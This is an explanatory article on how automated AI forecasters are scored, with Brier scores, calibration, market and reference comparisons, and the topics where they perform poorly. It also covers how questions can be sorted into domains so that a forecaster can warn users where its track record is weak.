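# Warning users when an automated forecaster's track record is weak

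## Automated forecasters and how their forecasts are scored

An automated forecaster is a computer system that gives probabilities for questions about future events, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting. Most of these systems now use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, with search tools. The Straits Times reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that start-ups sell such forecasts to hedge funds, companies and governments. Accuracy varies by type of question, and for many types few outcomes are known so far, so users often cannot tell how much to trust a probability. The system can estimate how well it has done on similar questions, adjust its probability, and warn the user or decline to answer where its past results are weak. Each of these steps requires a way to score forecasts.

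### Questions and how they resolve

A forecasting question has to be precise enough that people will later agree on the answer. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, defines the yes-or-no kind by two dates, a forecast date d and a later resolution date r. The task is to estimate

P(Y(r) = 1 | data up to d),

where Y is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The question resolves when the outcome becomes known and anyone can score the forecast. In early 2026 Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for people and machines, asked whether OpenAI would file papers for a share offering before March 15. Some of its questions ask for a number instead, for example how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

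### From question to probability

A language model's training data ends at some date, so it has to search for more recent facts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a session in which a system from the company FutureSearch estimated how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had read 16 websites and started three subagents, which are additional model processes that work on parts of the task. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7%. Its reasons included that at least 200 viruses cause colds and that few people were likely to keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness.

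Murphy's own system builds a forecast in at most ten steps. At each step the model records a probability, the main evidence on both sides and the open questions, then picks an action, such as searching the web, opening a page or fetching a data series. One test question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. In one run the probability fell from 0.5 to 0.05 after early results about failed renamings, rose to 0.65 after a search found President Trump's executive order, and ended at 0.28 after the model noted that the site used static map images, which are slow to update. The other four runs missed that point. The mean of all five was 0.57, and the question resolved No.

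Because single runs vary like this, developers combine several. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents research the question separately, then a supervisor model looks for disagreements in their reasoning and runs further searches to settle them. A last statistical step moves the probability away from 0.5, because language models tend to hedge. In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that many systems still use a simpler design, in which one model reads all the evidence together and gives a probability. They attribute recent progress largely to better search and tools.

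### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

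A forecaster gets the lowest, and so best, expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If an event's true chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p = q, and the second doesn't depend on the forecast, so even a forecast of 0.8 that matches the true chance has an expected score of 0.16.

Combining runs also helps because errors are squared. If two runs give 0.2 and 0.8, one will score 0.04 and the other 0.64 whatever happens, an average of 0.34, while their mean forecast of 0.5 will score 0.25. Alur and colleagues measured the gain on 498 questions from ForecastBench, which the research organisation Epoch AI describes as a continuously updated benchmark of AI forecasting. A single run scored 0.1182, the plain mean of ten runs 0.1140, the supervisor's version 0.1125, and the final corrected forecast 0.1076. Search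 made a far larger difference in their live test. On 64 prediction markets that closed in August 2025, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time.

### Calibration and discrimination

Poor calibration and poor discrimination can each worsen a Brier score. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 0.8, about 80% occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can have either without the other. For example, where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

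The Murphy decomposition splits the Brier score into these parts. It comes from a 1973 paper by Allan Murphy, a meteorologist and not the Murphy of the WorldAtlas example, and *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) credits it as the first decomposition of any forecasting score. In words:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Allan Murphy's names for the first two terms were reliability and resolution. The newer names, which *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses, avoid confusion with a question's resolving. To compute the terms, put all forecasts with the same probability into one group. Group k holds n_k forecasts at probability p_k, and a share f_k of its events happened; f is the share that happened overall. Then

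Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k (p_k − f_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k (f_k − f)² + f(1 − f).

For example, a forecaster might assign a probability of 0.8 to 50 events, of which 35 happen, and 0.2 to another 50, of which 15 happen. The events happen at rates of 0.7 and 0.3 in the two groups and 0.5 overall. Miscalibration is 0.1² = 0.01, discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04, and uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 would have removed the miscalibration and lowered the score to 0.21. A lower score than that would require better information about the individual events.

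Real forecasts take many values, so the analyst has to choose how to group them. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) warns that small changes in the grouping can distort the calibration term, though less so in large datasets. A newer method, described in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), uses an algorithm to derive the groups from the data and yields an exact decomposition, but it cannot make up for a shortage of resolved questions.

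### Reference forecasts and excess error

A Brier score of 0.10 may be excellent on hard questions and poor on questions that were nearly settled when the forecaster answered. In Murphy's tests, differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance. The remedy is to score a simple alternative on the same questions. Such a reference forecast may be a market price or the past frequency of similar events. Excess error is the difference:

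excess error = forecaster's Brier score − reference forecast's Brier score

Above zero, the user would have done better with the reference.

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search or background information. They compared the models' forecasts with the weakest sensible reference, a constant forecast equal to the share of questions in the sample that resolved Yes. Alur and colleagues used market prices as their reference, which are much harder to beat.

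| Forecaster | Questions | Brier score | Reference forecast | Excess error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 76 market questions from ForecastBench | 0.0753 | Market price, 0.0965 | −0.0212 | Alur and colleagues |
| AIA Forecaster | 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets | 0.1258 | Market price, 0.1106 | +0.0152 | Alur and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.1, no search | 1,502 Polymarket questions | 0.183 | Overall frequency, 0.216 | −0.033 | Li and colleagues |
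| Qwen2.5 7B, no search | 1,502 Polymarket questions | 0.234 | Overall frequency, 0.216 | +0.018 | Li and colleagues |

The AIA Forecaster scored better than the market on one question set and worse on the other. The set where it did better is small, and the system had access to the market price there, though it still scored 0.085 without it. Excess error is also hard to interpret without knowing the reference forecast. Opus 4.1 has the lowest excess error in the table, but it was measured against a forecast that ignores what each question is about.

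Simple reference forecasts can be hard to beat. Murphy built one from market prices where they existed and past frequencies elsewhere, then compared four search-equipped systems with it. Only Murphy's own system beat the reference overall by a statistically significant margin.

### How good the systems are in late 2026

On ordinary short-range questions, the best automated forecasters now perform at about the level of the best humans. On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times noted that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and that the Cup's forecasts extend only four months ahead. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), from the newsletter Telling the Future, had already compared recent tournament results to exhibition matches. The newsletter's writer works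 with the forecasting company Preseen.

Metaculus ran a stricter comparison in the spring. Ten professional forecasters and a team of leading bots answered the same 99 questions, with the professionals' forecasts hidden from the bots. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy and negative scores mean the professionals were more accurate, the bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Because the interval includes zero, the result does not show which team was more accurate, but it does not prove they were equally accurate either. In the second quarter of 2025 the score had been −20.03. Individual bots did worse than the team, which matters to a user who consults a single system. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot.

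The third result is a comparison with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The p-value for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was 0.41, so a gap of that size would not be unusual if the two were equally accurate. The values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Earlier claims of parity mostly relied on backtests, which use past questions and can leak later information to the system. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus synthesis from before the spring result, rejected those claims as inconclusive. ForecastBench avoids such leaks because the systems answer before the outcomes occur.

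Good Judgment raised another problem with the comparison a week later, in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams usually do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the matter, but the institute concedes that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. The institute announced a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

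An analysis by the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line* illustrates the extrapolation. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. On those they scored 0.0830 against the market's 0.1003, an excess error of −0.0173. Cassi's excess error was −0.0220, but on entirely different questions, so humans and machine can be compared only through their error relative to the market price. Dominus checked whether the human set was unusually easy or hard and found that correcting for the mix of questions changed the human figure by only 0.0006. The comparison looks sound for the superforecasters of 2024, but it cannot show how a team of them would do today with current tools, so Good Judgment's objection stands on that point.

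Dominus also found that 442 of 527 entries on ForecastBench did significantly worse than the market price, and that none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison was slightly harsh because it used the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the one entrants saw. Still, much of the accuracy on market questions comes from the price itself. Without it, the benchmark's own baseline models did barely better than a constant forecast of 0.5. Alur and colleagues conclude that scores a system earns when it can see a market price may overstate its ability where no market exists.

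### What an average leaves open for one answer

None of these averages shows how far to trust the 7% forecast for respiratory infections in 2040, and the outcome will not show it either. If infections do halve, the forecast will score badly (0.93² = 0.8649), but events that deserve a 7% forecast still happen 7% of the time. Evidence about a single forecast has to come from resolved questions of a similar kind, and an overall average mixes those with other kinds.

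Suppose a system beats its reference by 0.02 on 900 questions and loses to it by 0.10 on another 100. Its overall excess error is a respectable −0.008, but a user whose question resembles the 100 would be better off with the reference. Such gaps are realistic. Li and colleagues found that scores varied much more between topics within one model than between versions of Claude. A benchmark's score also depends on its mix of questions. By Dominus's count, half of ForecastBench's market questions were priced within 0.05 of 0 or 1, meaning traders already considered the outcome nearly certain. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from Astral Codex Ten, lists long-range and conditional questions among those where nobody yet knows how far the recent success extends.

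A system that warns its users about such gaps has six working parts, in this order:

1. Sort: place the question in a domain, a group of questions that the system treats as alike when it judges reliability.
2. Estimate: work out the excess error in that domain from the track record, meaning past forecasts on resolved questions, and state how uncertain the estimate is.
3. Correct: adjust the probability where the track record supports a change.
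4. Decide: answer normally, answer with a warning, or abstain, which means giving no probability.
5. Tell: put the warning in terms that the user can act on.
6. Check: score the forecast when the question resolves, and use many such results to test whether the warnings fell on the right questions.

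## Where automated forecasters do badly, and why

A warning has to distinguish between the reasons a system might be called weak on a topic, because the user should respond differently to each. In finance, for example, outcomes may be unpredictable, or a market price may be a better guide than the system. The system's probabilities may also be too extreme, or too few of its finance questions may have resolved to judge it.

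### Four conditions behind a warning

| Condition | What the resolved questions show | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard for everyone | The system and the best reference both score badly, so excess error is near zero | To know that the outcome is very uncertain |
| Worse than a simple reference | Excess error is above zero | The reference forecast |
| Miscalibrated | Events happen more or less often than the probabilities state | A corrected probability |
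| Thin record | Too few outcomes to judge accuracy either way | To know that the system is untested here |

An automated forecaster can do badly in more than one way at once. For example, a system that gives 0.9 to events that happen half the time has a Brier score of 0.41, where lower is better. It is miscalibrated, and it also does worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, which scores 0.25. Correcting its forecasts to 0.5 would remove the excess error. A system that already gives 0.5 to the same events is perfectly calibrated, but it may still score much worse than a market whose traders know more about each event, and recalibrating it would not close that gap.

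Many studies report a Brier score or a share of correct answers for each topic without a reference forecast for that topic, so readers can't tell whether a bad figure comes from hard questions or a bad forecaster. A Brier score above 0.25 does indicate a bad forecaster, because answering 0.5 to every question would have scored better.

### Questions that are hard or easy for every method

The clearest evidence on difficulty comes from Murphy, who compared several methods on 400 ForecastBench questions. Half came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The rest came from five data sources, with 40 questions each, and were about how a published figure would change over the following weeks or months. Murphy's own system scored as follows, with the paper's index converted to ordinary Brier scores.

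| Source | Typical question | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Finance | Will this share close higher than today? | 0.254 |
| FRED, a US economic database | Will this interest rate or index rise? | 0.219 |
| DBnomics | Will it be warmer at this French weather station? | 0.154 |
| Wikipedia | Will a vaccine for this disease exist by next month? | 0.029 |
| Manifold, a prediction market | Various events, with the market price shown | 0.009 |

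Every method in the comparison did about as well as a coin toss on share prices. Murphy attributes this to prices following an approximate random walk, in which past movements give almost no clue to the next one. Shares in the food company Campbell's, for example, later fell from about $30 on the forecast date to about $20, and nothing available at the time pointed to the fall. The best forecast for such a question is close to 0.5, so warning users that a system giving 0.5 is unreliable on shares would lead them to look for a better forecast that probably does not exist.

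Wikipedia questions are easy because many of them almost always resolve the same way. In ForecastBench's past data, questions about new vaccines never resolved Yes, and questions about swimming world records resolved Yes 99% of the time. Some questions from ACLED, a database of armed conflict, are similarly predictable, such as whether violence in a country will rise tenfold. A forecaster can score almost perfectly on such questions by repeating the usual outcome, so a low Brier score in these domains is weak evidence of skill. Answering many of these questions also makes a system's overall record look better than its skill warrants.

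On temperature questions, a general-purpose forecaster did worse than a simple formula. Murphy found that language models handled seasonal data badly and replaced the model on these questions with a calculation from temperatures on the same dates in earlier years. The calculation scored 0.154, while Cassi AI's forecasting system scored about 0.240 (lower is better), so the questions were not hard for every method. A user with access to weather records would have been better off with the formula.

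A single source can also include questions that are easier and harder to forecast. Of the 36 economic series behind the FRED questions, Murphy judged that about eight follow persistent trends, 18 are effectively random walks, and the rest fall in between. An average score across all of them understates how well a system can forecast a steadily falling interest rate and overstates how well it can forecast an exchange rate.

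The question itself accounted for most of the variance in Murphy's scores, as noted earlier. The full breakdown covers 12 versions of the forecasting setup, 400 questions and five runs of each:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Question | 62.2% |
| Method | 2.7% |
| Everything else | 35.1% |

The figure for method is small partly because the 12 configurations came from one research project and probably differed less than rival commercial systems do. "Everything else" includes chance differences between runs and cases where one method does unusually well or badly on particular questions. Those cases matter most for a warning, but the analysis cannot separate them from the noise. It does show that differences in raw Brier scores between domains mostly reflect differences in the questions.

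### Topic by topic

Li and colleagues report the largest set of results by topic. Their 3,000 questions come from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets and fall into nine categories. The scores here cover the half that resolved on or after June 30, 2025, a cutoff meant to keep the outcomes out of the models' training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data runs to January 2026, so it may include some of those outcomes.

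Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 in its best category and 0.205 in its worst, while the largest gap between any two Claude models that the study compared was 0.009. The best and worst categories also changed from model to model:

| Category | Questions | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102 | 0.229 | 0.147 | 0.149 | 0.143 |
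| Weather | 115 | 0.123 | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.210 | 0.171 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.159 | 0.170 | 0.178 | 0.274 | 0.179 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.179 | 0.219 | 0.183 | 0.220 | 0.205 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.229 | 0.216 |

Geopolitics was Opus 4.1's best category and the worst for its successor, Opus 4.6. But the category had only 34 questions, and six that the older model got confidently right and the newer one confidently wrong would be enough to produce the whole gap. That is too little evidence to justify warning users of Opus 4.6 about geopolitics or reassuring users of Opus 4.1. The difference between weather and sports is more reliable, because both categories are larger and every model did better on weather.

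Li and colleagues compared the models with the overall frequency of Yes outcomes, not with a reference for each category, so it is unclear whether the models were good at weather or the weather questions were easy. The only clear case of a forecaster doing worse than a trivial alternative is the 7B Qwen model, which scored 0.274 on science and technology. Nearly half the questions are in a category called "other", which doesn't identify their topic.

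The models tended to miss the same questions. The correlation of squared errors on individual questions averaged 0.62 for pairs of models and 0.75 for pairs of Claude models. A user who asks a second Claude model for confirmation therefore gets much less independent evidence than the agreement suggests.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models on 300 questions from KalshiBench, a set drawn from the US exchange Kalshi, and broke down the results by category for Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate of the five. The published KalshiBench tables also include the outcomes by category, so the model's score in each category can be compared with the score of a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved Yes.

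| Category | Questions | Claude Opus 4.5 | Category frequency | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 47 | 0.187 | 0.231 | −0.044 |
| Sports | 83 | 0.193 | 0.227 | −0.034 |
| Elections | 24 | 0.172 | 0.165 | +0.007 |
| Crypto | 11 | 0.240 | 0.198 | +0.042 |
| Financials | 8 | 0.203 | 0.109 | +0.094 |
| Mentions (will someone say a given word?) | 19 | 0.357 | 0.233 | +0.124 |

Elections are the model's best category in this table by Brier score but are unremarkable by excess error, because only a fifth of the election questions resolved Yes and a constant forecast did slightly better than the model. The score of 0.203 on financials is less impressive than it looks because seven of the eight questions resolved No. The constant forecast has an unfair advantage because it uses the frequency of Yes in each category, which nobody knew in advance, and this advantage is largest in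 the smallest categories. The excess error on mentions is too large for this to explain, but 19 questions is a very small sample.

Nel's category table leaves out politics and companies, two of the four largest categories, which together account for 85 of the 300 questions. The overall score of 0.227 implies that Opus 4.5 averaged about 0.265 on those 85, worse than if it had answered 0.5 to every question. Readers of the table therefore can't see that both categories were among the weak ones.

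All the models in these studies now have stronger successors, and most of the tests allowed no search, so the particular rankings have probably changed. A new model version does not necessarily keep the old one's strengths. The finding more likely to last is that categories such as "politics" or "sports" have no fixed difficulty. Sports was the worst category for three of the six models in the Polymarket study, but one of the better ones for Opus 4.5 on Kalshi.

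### Worse than the market price

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, compared ten models with the prices of 150 Kalshi markets, 30 in each of five categories. The models forecast each market at five points between its opening and its close, once with web search and once without, which produced 15,000 forecasts. They did not see the price. The measure was the Brier skill score:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

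A positive value means that the model beat the market. With search, the results by category were as follows.

| Category | Models that beat the market | Skill of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 2 of 10 | +0.294 |
| Macroeconomics | 3 of 10 | +0.163 |
| Science and technology | 0 of 10 | −0.154 |
| Politics | 0 of 10 | −0.379 |
| Financial markets | 0 of 10 | −0.609 |

In the last three categories, a user who could see the market price should have preferred it to any of the ten models. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and five forecasts on the same market are not five independent tests, so the exact values are uncertain. All ten models did worse than the price, which is suggestive, but models often make the same mistakes, so this is weaker evidence than ten independent results would be.

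Timing mattered even more than topic. Opus 4.5 had a skill of +0.167 just after markets opened and −0.829 just before they closed. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that searches well can beat early prices because they reflect few trades, while late prices reflect much more information. Models also did worse when the market price implied a more certain outcome. Seven of the ten models beat the price when it was between 0.4 and 0.6, and none did when it was below 0.1 or above 0.9.

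A large negative skill can mean a small practical loss. If a market scores 0.010 and a model scores 0.018, the model's skill is −0.8, but its excess error is only 0.008. A large disagreement with a market price near 0 or 1 is a more useful warning sign. Among forecasts where Opus 4.5 differed from the price by more than 0.2, the model won 81% of the time when the price was near 0.5 (68 forecasts), but only 20% of the time when the price was near 0 or 1 (81 forecasts).

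ForecastBench is a much larger test, with 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions. Most entries did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due. Dominus also calculated the score an entrant would have received by submitting the older market price given in its prompt, unchanged. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 did no better.

The problem is clearest in the benchmark's own baseline models, which the organisers ran on identical questions with and without the price. Including the price greatly improved their forecasts, but their typical score with it still corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.102, against 0.085 for repeating the price unchanged. On average, the models' adjustments to the price made the forecast worse.

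Dominus's data also support the finding about certainty. The average entrant did best relative to the market when the price was closest to 0.5. Excess error differed between the most and least certain markets by 0.035 for the average entrant and by 0.013 for the 90 strongest entries. Because a system can observe the market's certainty before it answers, it can use that certainty to identify questions on which the price deserves more trust than the forecast.

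### When news makes a forecast worse

The effect of recent information on a forecaster's performance depends on the topic. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 questions from early and mid-2025, 25 in each of six categories. The models answered first from memory, then with up to ten news extracts from before each question's creation date. The figures below are averages over the four models.

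| Category | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

With 25 questions in a category, a single question changes a model's score by four percentage points, so the smaller changes mean little. The high figure for geopolitics may also reflect questions with obvious answers, since the study gives no baseline for comparison. The most useful part of the study is its analysis of how news misled the models.

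Karkar and Chopra describe three patterns of failure. First, models gave recent headlines more weight than longer experience. Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on June 13, a model correctly answered No from memory, then switched to Yes after reading about record highs. Second, models trusted rumours. After reports that US tariffs on China might reach 150%, a model expected them to reach that level by the end of June. Third, models confused different meanings of the same term. One question was about applications to MATS, an academic programme, but the search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model answered the wrong question.

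TimeSeek found a similar split when models could search for themselves. Search improved the forecasts of all ten models in sports and macroeconomics, but worsened those of seven in politics and six in science and technology. On politics, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market without search, with a skill of −0.005, but fell to −0.484 with it. The two studies agree on sports and technology but not on finance, where search helped only five of the ten models in TimeSeek. A system's track record without search is therefore a poor guide to its performance with search, even on the same topics.

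### Miscalibration, real and apparent

Miscalibration can account for part of a bad score. In Nel's results, Opus 4.5 was overconfident at both ends of the scale. Of the 36 questions it gave a probability below 0.1 (0.05 on average), 19% resolved Yes. Of the 20 questions it gave a probability above 0.9 (0.95 on average), only 70% resolved Yes. Murphy reports that the direction of miscalibration can differ between sources, with overconfidence on Polymarket questions and underconfidence on temperatures. Applying the same correction to all questions would improve forecasts in one domain and worsen them in the other.

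For other forecasts, miscalibration was the smaller problem. Li and colleagues split the Brier score of Claude Opus into its parts:

0.193 = 0.012 (miscalibration) − 0.034 (discrimination) + 0.215 (uncertainty)

Perfect calibration would have lowered the score only to 0.181. The model's main weakness was poor discrimination, which is unsurprising for a model that saw only the question.

Some apparent miscalibration comes from a fault in the test. Nel asked each model for a yes-or-no answer and for its confidence that the answer was yes. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of at least 50% on 299 of 300 questions, although only 40% of them resolved Yes. If it had answered Yes almost every time, about 40% of its answers would have been right, but 65% were. It probably answered No to many questions and then gave its confidence in No. Scoring those numbers as probabilities of Yes reverses the forecasts,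 so we can learn little about them from the model's very poor Brier score of 0.433. Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning worsened calibration relies on this model and is therefore doubtful.

The same fault appears in Karkar and Chopra's results. They report that GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly with a Brier score of 0.40. If the stated probabilities had matched the answers, the 22 correct forecasts could have contributed at most 0.25 each and the three wrong ones at most 1 each, so the average could not have exceeded 0.34. A score of 0.40 is impossible unless some of the numbers meant something else. A warning system that stored such numbers without checking them would warn users that a fairly accurate forecaster was very poor.

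### The form of the question

Questions on the same topic can differ in what they ask for. Metaculus also split its spring 2026 comparison of bots and professionals by question type. A positive score again means the bots did better.

| Question type | Questions, spring 2026 | Score, spring 2026 | Score, second quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 21 | +3.47 | −23.2 |
| Yes or no | 63 | −2.51 | −14.8 |
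| Multiple choice | 9 | −5.02 | −32.9 |

Metaculus advises against relying on these differences, and nine multiple-choice questions are a small sample. But bots also did worst on multiple choice in both earlier tournaments for which Metaculus reports the comparison, so the pattern deserves further testing. The large improvement in every row is a reason not to judge a 2026 system by a 2025 result.

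Automated forecasters have a more serious weakness on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a particular party wins the next election. Such questions are attractive because they bear directly on decisions, and companies including FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The account gives no figures for how much worse they did.

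Experts at the institute expected automated systems' forecasting ability to improve gradually. They would not guess whether current systems were better than an average intelligent person, but thought they were still worse than top superforecasters. A new benchmark was in preparation. Until its results arrive, the record is thin and includes one test, which was unfavourable and is now outdated.

The record on conditional questions will also grow slowly, because a forecast of what happens if a condition holds can only be scored when the condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, 100 conditional questions will yield about 20 usable outcomes. A system that sorts questions by topic alone would put "Will there be a crash?" and "Will there be a crash if this party wins?" together under economics, and would apply its record on the first kind to the second.

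### Forecasts of AI progress

Automated forecasters also do badly on questions about AI itself, a weakness that a broad label such as "technology" hides. Astral Codex Ten reports that leading forecasters, both human and automated, have underestimated the speed of AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year at only 5%, but AI did solve one of these famous open problems in mathematics.

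The most detailed numbers are about human forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
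| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exact on mathematics and too high on software repairs and public concern, but their largest misses on technical ability and commercial success were underestimates. The group gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological, chemical and nuclear risk from medium to high, which OpenAI then did. A general disbelief in rapid progress cannot explain the errors, because half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

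Skill and expertise have not reliably prevented forecasting errors. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in that survey, made new forecasts on January 14, 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written with ten months of the forecast period left, Cotra said the software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores a broader set of 38 questions from a 2022 tournament on AI, climate, nuclear and biological risks. Superforecasters and subject specialists were about equally accurate overall, so no group of experts is an obvious source of better reference forecasts.

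One explanation for the underestimates is that the usual forecasting method fails in AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust slightly for present circumstances. In AI, it may work better to reason from a general theory, such as the idea that models improve predictably with more computing power. If so, the underestimates are systematic and should continue.

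The other explanation is that the misses amount to one mistake, because AI abilities tend to advance together. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten AI milestones a 5% chance. If those forecasts were right and the milestones were independent, three or more would happen only about 1% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence of bad forecasting. But if all ten depended on the same advance, they would all happen 5% of the time. Ten misses would then be little more evidence of bad forecasting than one, and forecasters might do no worse than usual in future.

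The second argument is right that a long list of missed AI milestones contains far fewer independent tests than entries. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore the pattern, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress over several years, despite having the chance to learn from earlier misses. A user who asks about AI progress should know that past forecasts have tended to be underestimates, and that the size of the error is poorly established.

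Changing the instructions has not solved the problem. Astral Codex Ten asked the institute's experts about telling an AI forecaster to assume that AI will advance quickly. They said the forecaster then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out how the assumption affects each one.

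## Sorting questions into domains

Before a system can estimate its reliability on a new question, it has to decide which past questions count as similar. Suppose a user asks in early December 2026 whether Kenya's central bank will cut its main interest rate by June 30, 2027. The relevant past questions could be those about economics, those about Africa, those with about seven months to run, or the 25 with the closest wording. Each choice gives a different track record and perhaps a different warning.

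Researchers have mostly sorted forecasting questions using fixed topic lists. Most evidence on topic trees and nearest neighbours comes from other tasks, such as finding where a language model fails at mathematics or choosing which model should answer a query, so it is less certain how well they work for forecasts.

### A fixed list of topics

A language model receives the question's text and a list of topics with short definitions, and picks one topic. The system then looks up the forecaster's record on that topic. Karkar and Chopra used Gemini 2.5 Flash for this step, with six categories of five sub-categories each. The Kenyan question would fit "economic indicators" under finance, because the definition mentions interest rates. If a question fitted several categories, the model had to pick the one closest to the question's main focus. It could label a question irrelevant but could not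 invent a category.

Sorting questions into domains takes few resources, and users can easily understand a phrase such as "our record on economics". It works less well where topics overlap. A question about US tariffs on China fits both "domestic policy" under politics and "trade and economics" under geopolitics, so a small change in wording could move it to a category with a different record.

Fixed rules avoid that inconsistency. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) sorted Kalshi markets by the exchange's codes and Polymarket markets by word patterns in their titles. The same title always gets the same label, but 42.5% of the Polymarket markets ended up in "other", where a forecaster's track record is a poor guide to any particular question. The nine categories that Li and colleagues used had the same problem, and left only 14 questions each in finance and entertainment. The six categories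 in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) also left some forecasting questions unsorted.

Domains can still be very uneven in size when almost every question fits a named topic. Murphy used a language model to sort 113 Metaculus questions into ten topics. Domestic politics received 35 questions and financial markets received two. Only two questions went into "other", one of them the WorldAtlas question about the Gulf of America.

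### A tree of broad and narrow topics

A tree keeps broad and narrow topics at the same time, so the system can use a narrow one where it has enough questions and a broader one where it does not. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, build such a tree automatically from a set of test items:

1. A language model describes the ability that each item tests, without mentioning the item's specific content.
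2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have vectors close together.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the items into groups, then divides each group again. At each step it tries several numbers of groups and keeps the one that separates the items most cleanly.
4. A language model names each branch by summarising the branches below it.

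To place a new question, the system computes its vector and starts at the top of the tree. At each fork, it takes the branch whose centre is nearest to the vector. The Kenyan question might pass from economics to monetary policy, and then to rate decisions in emerging economies. The system outputs the whole path, with a record at every level.

Sorting questions into narrow domains can reveal large differences in accuracy that a single score would hide. On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of those about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometry.

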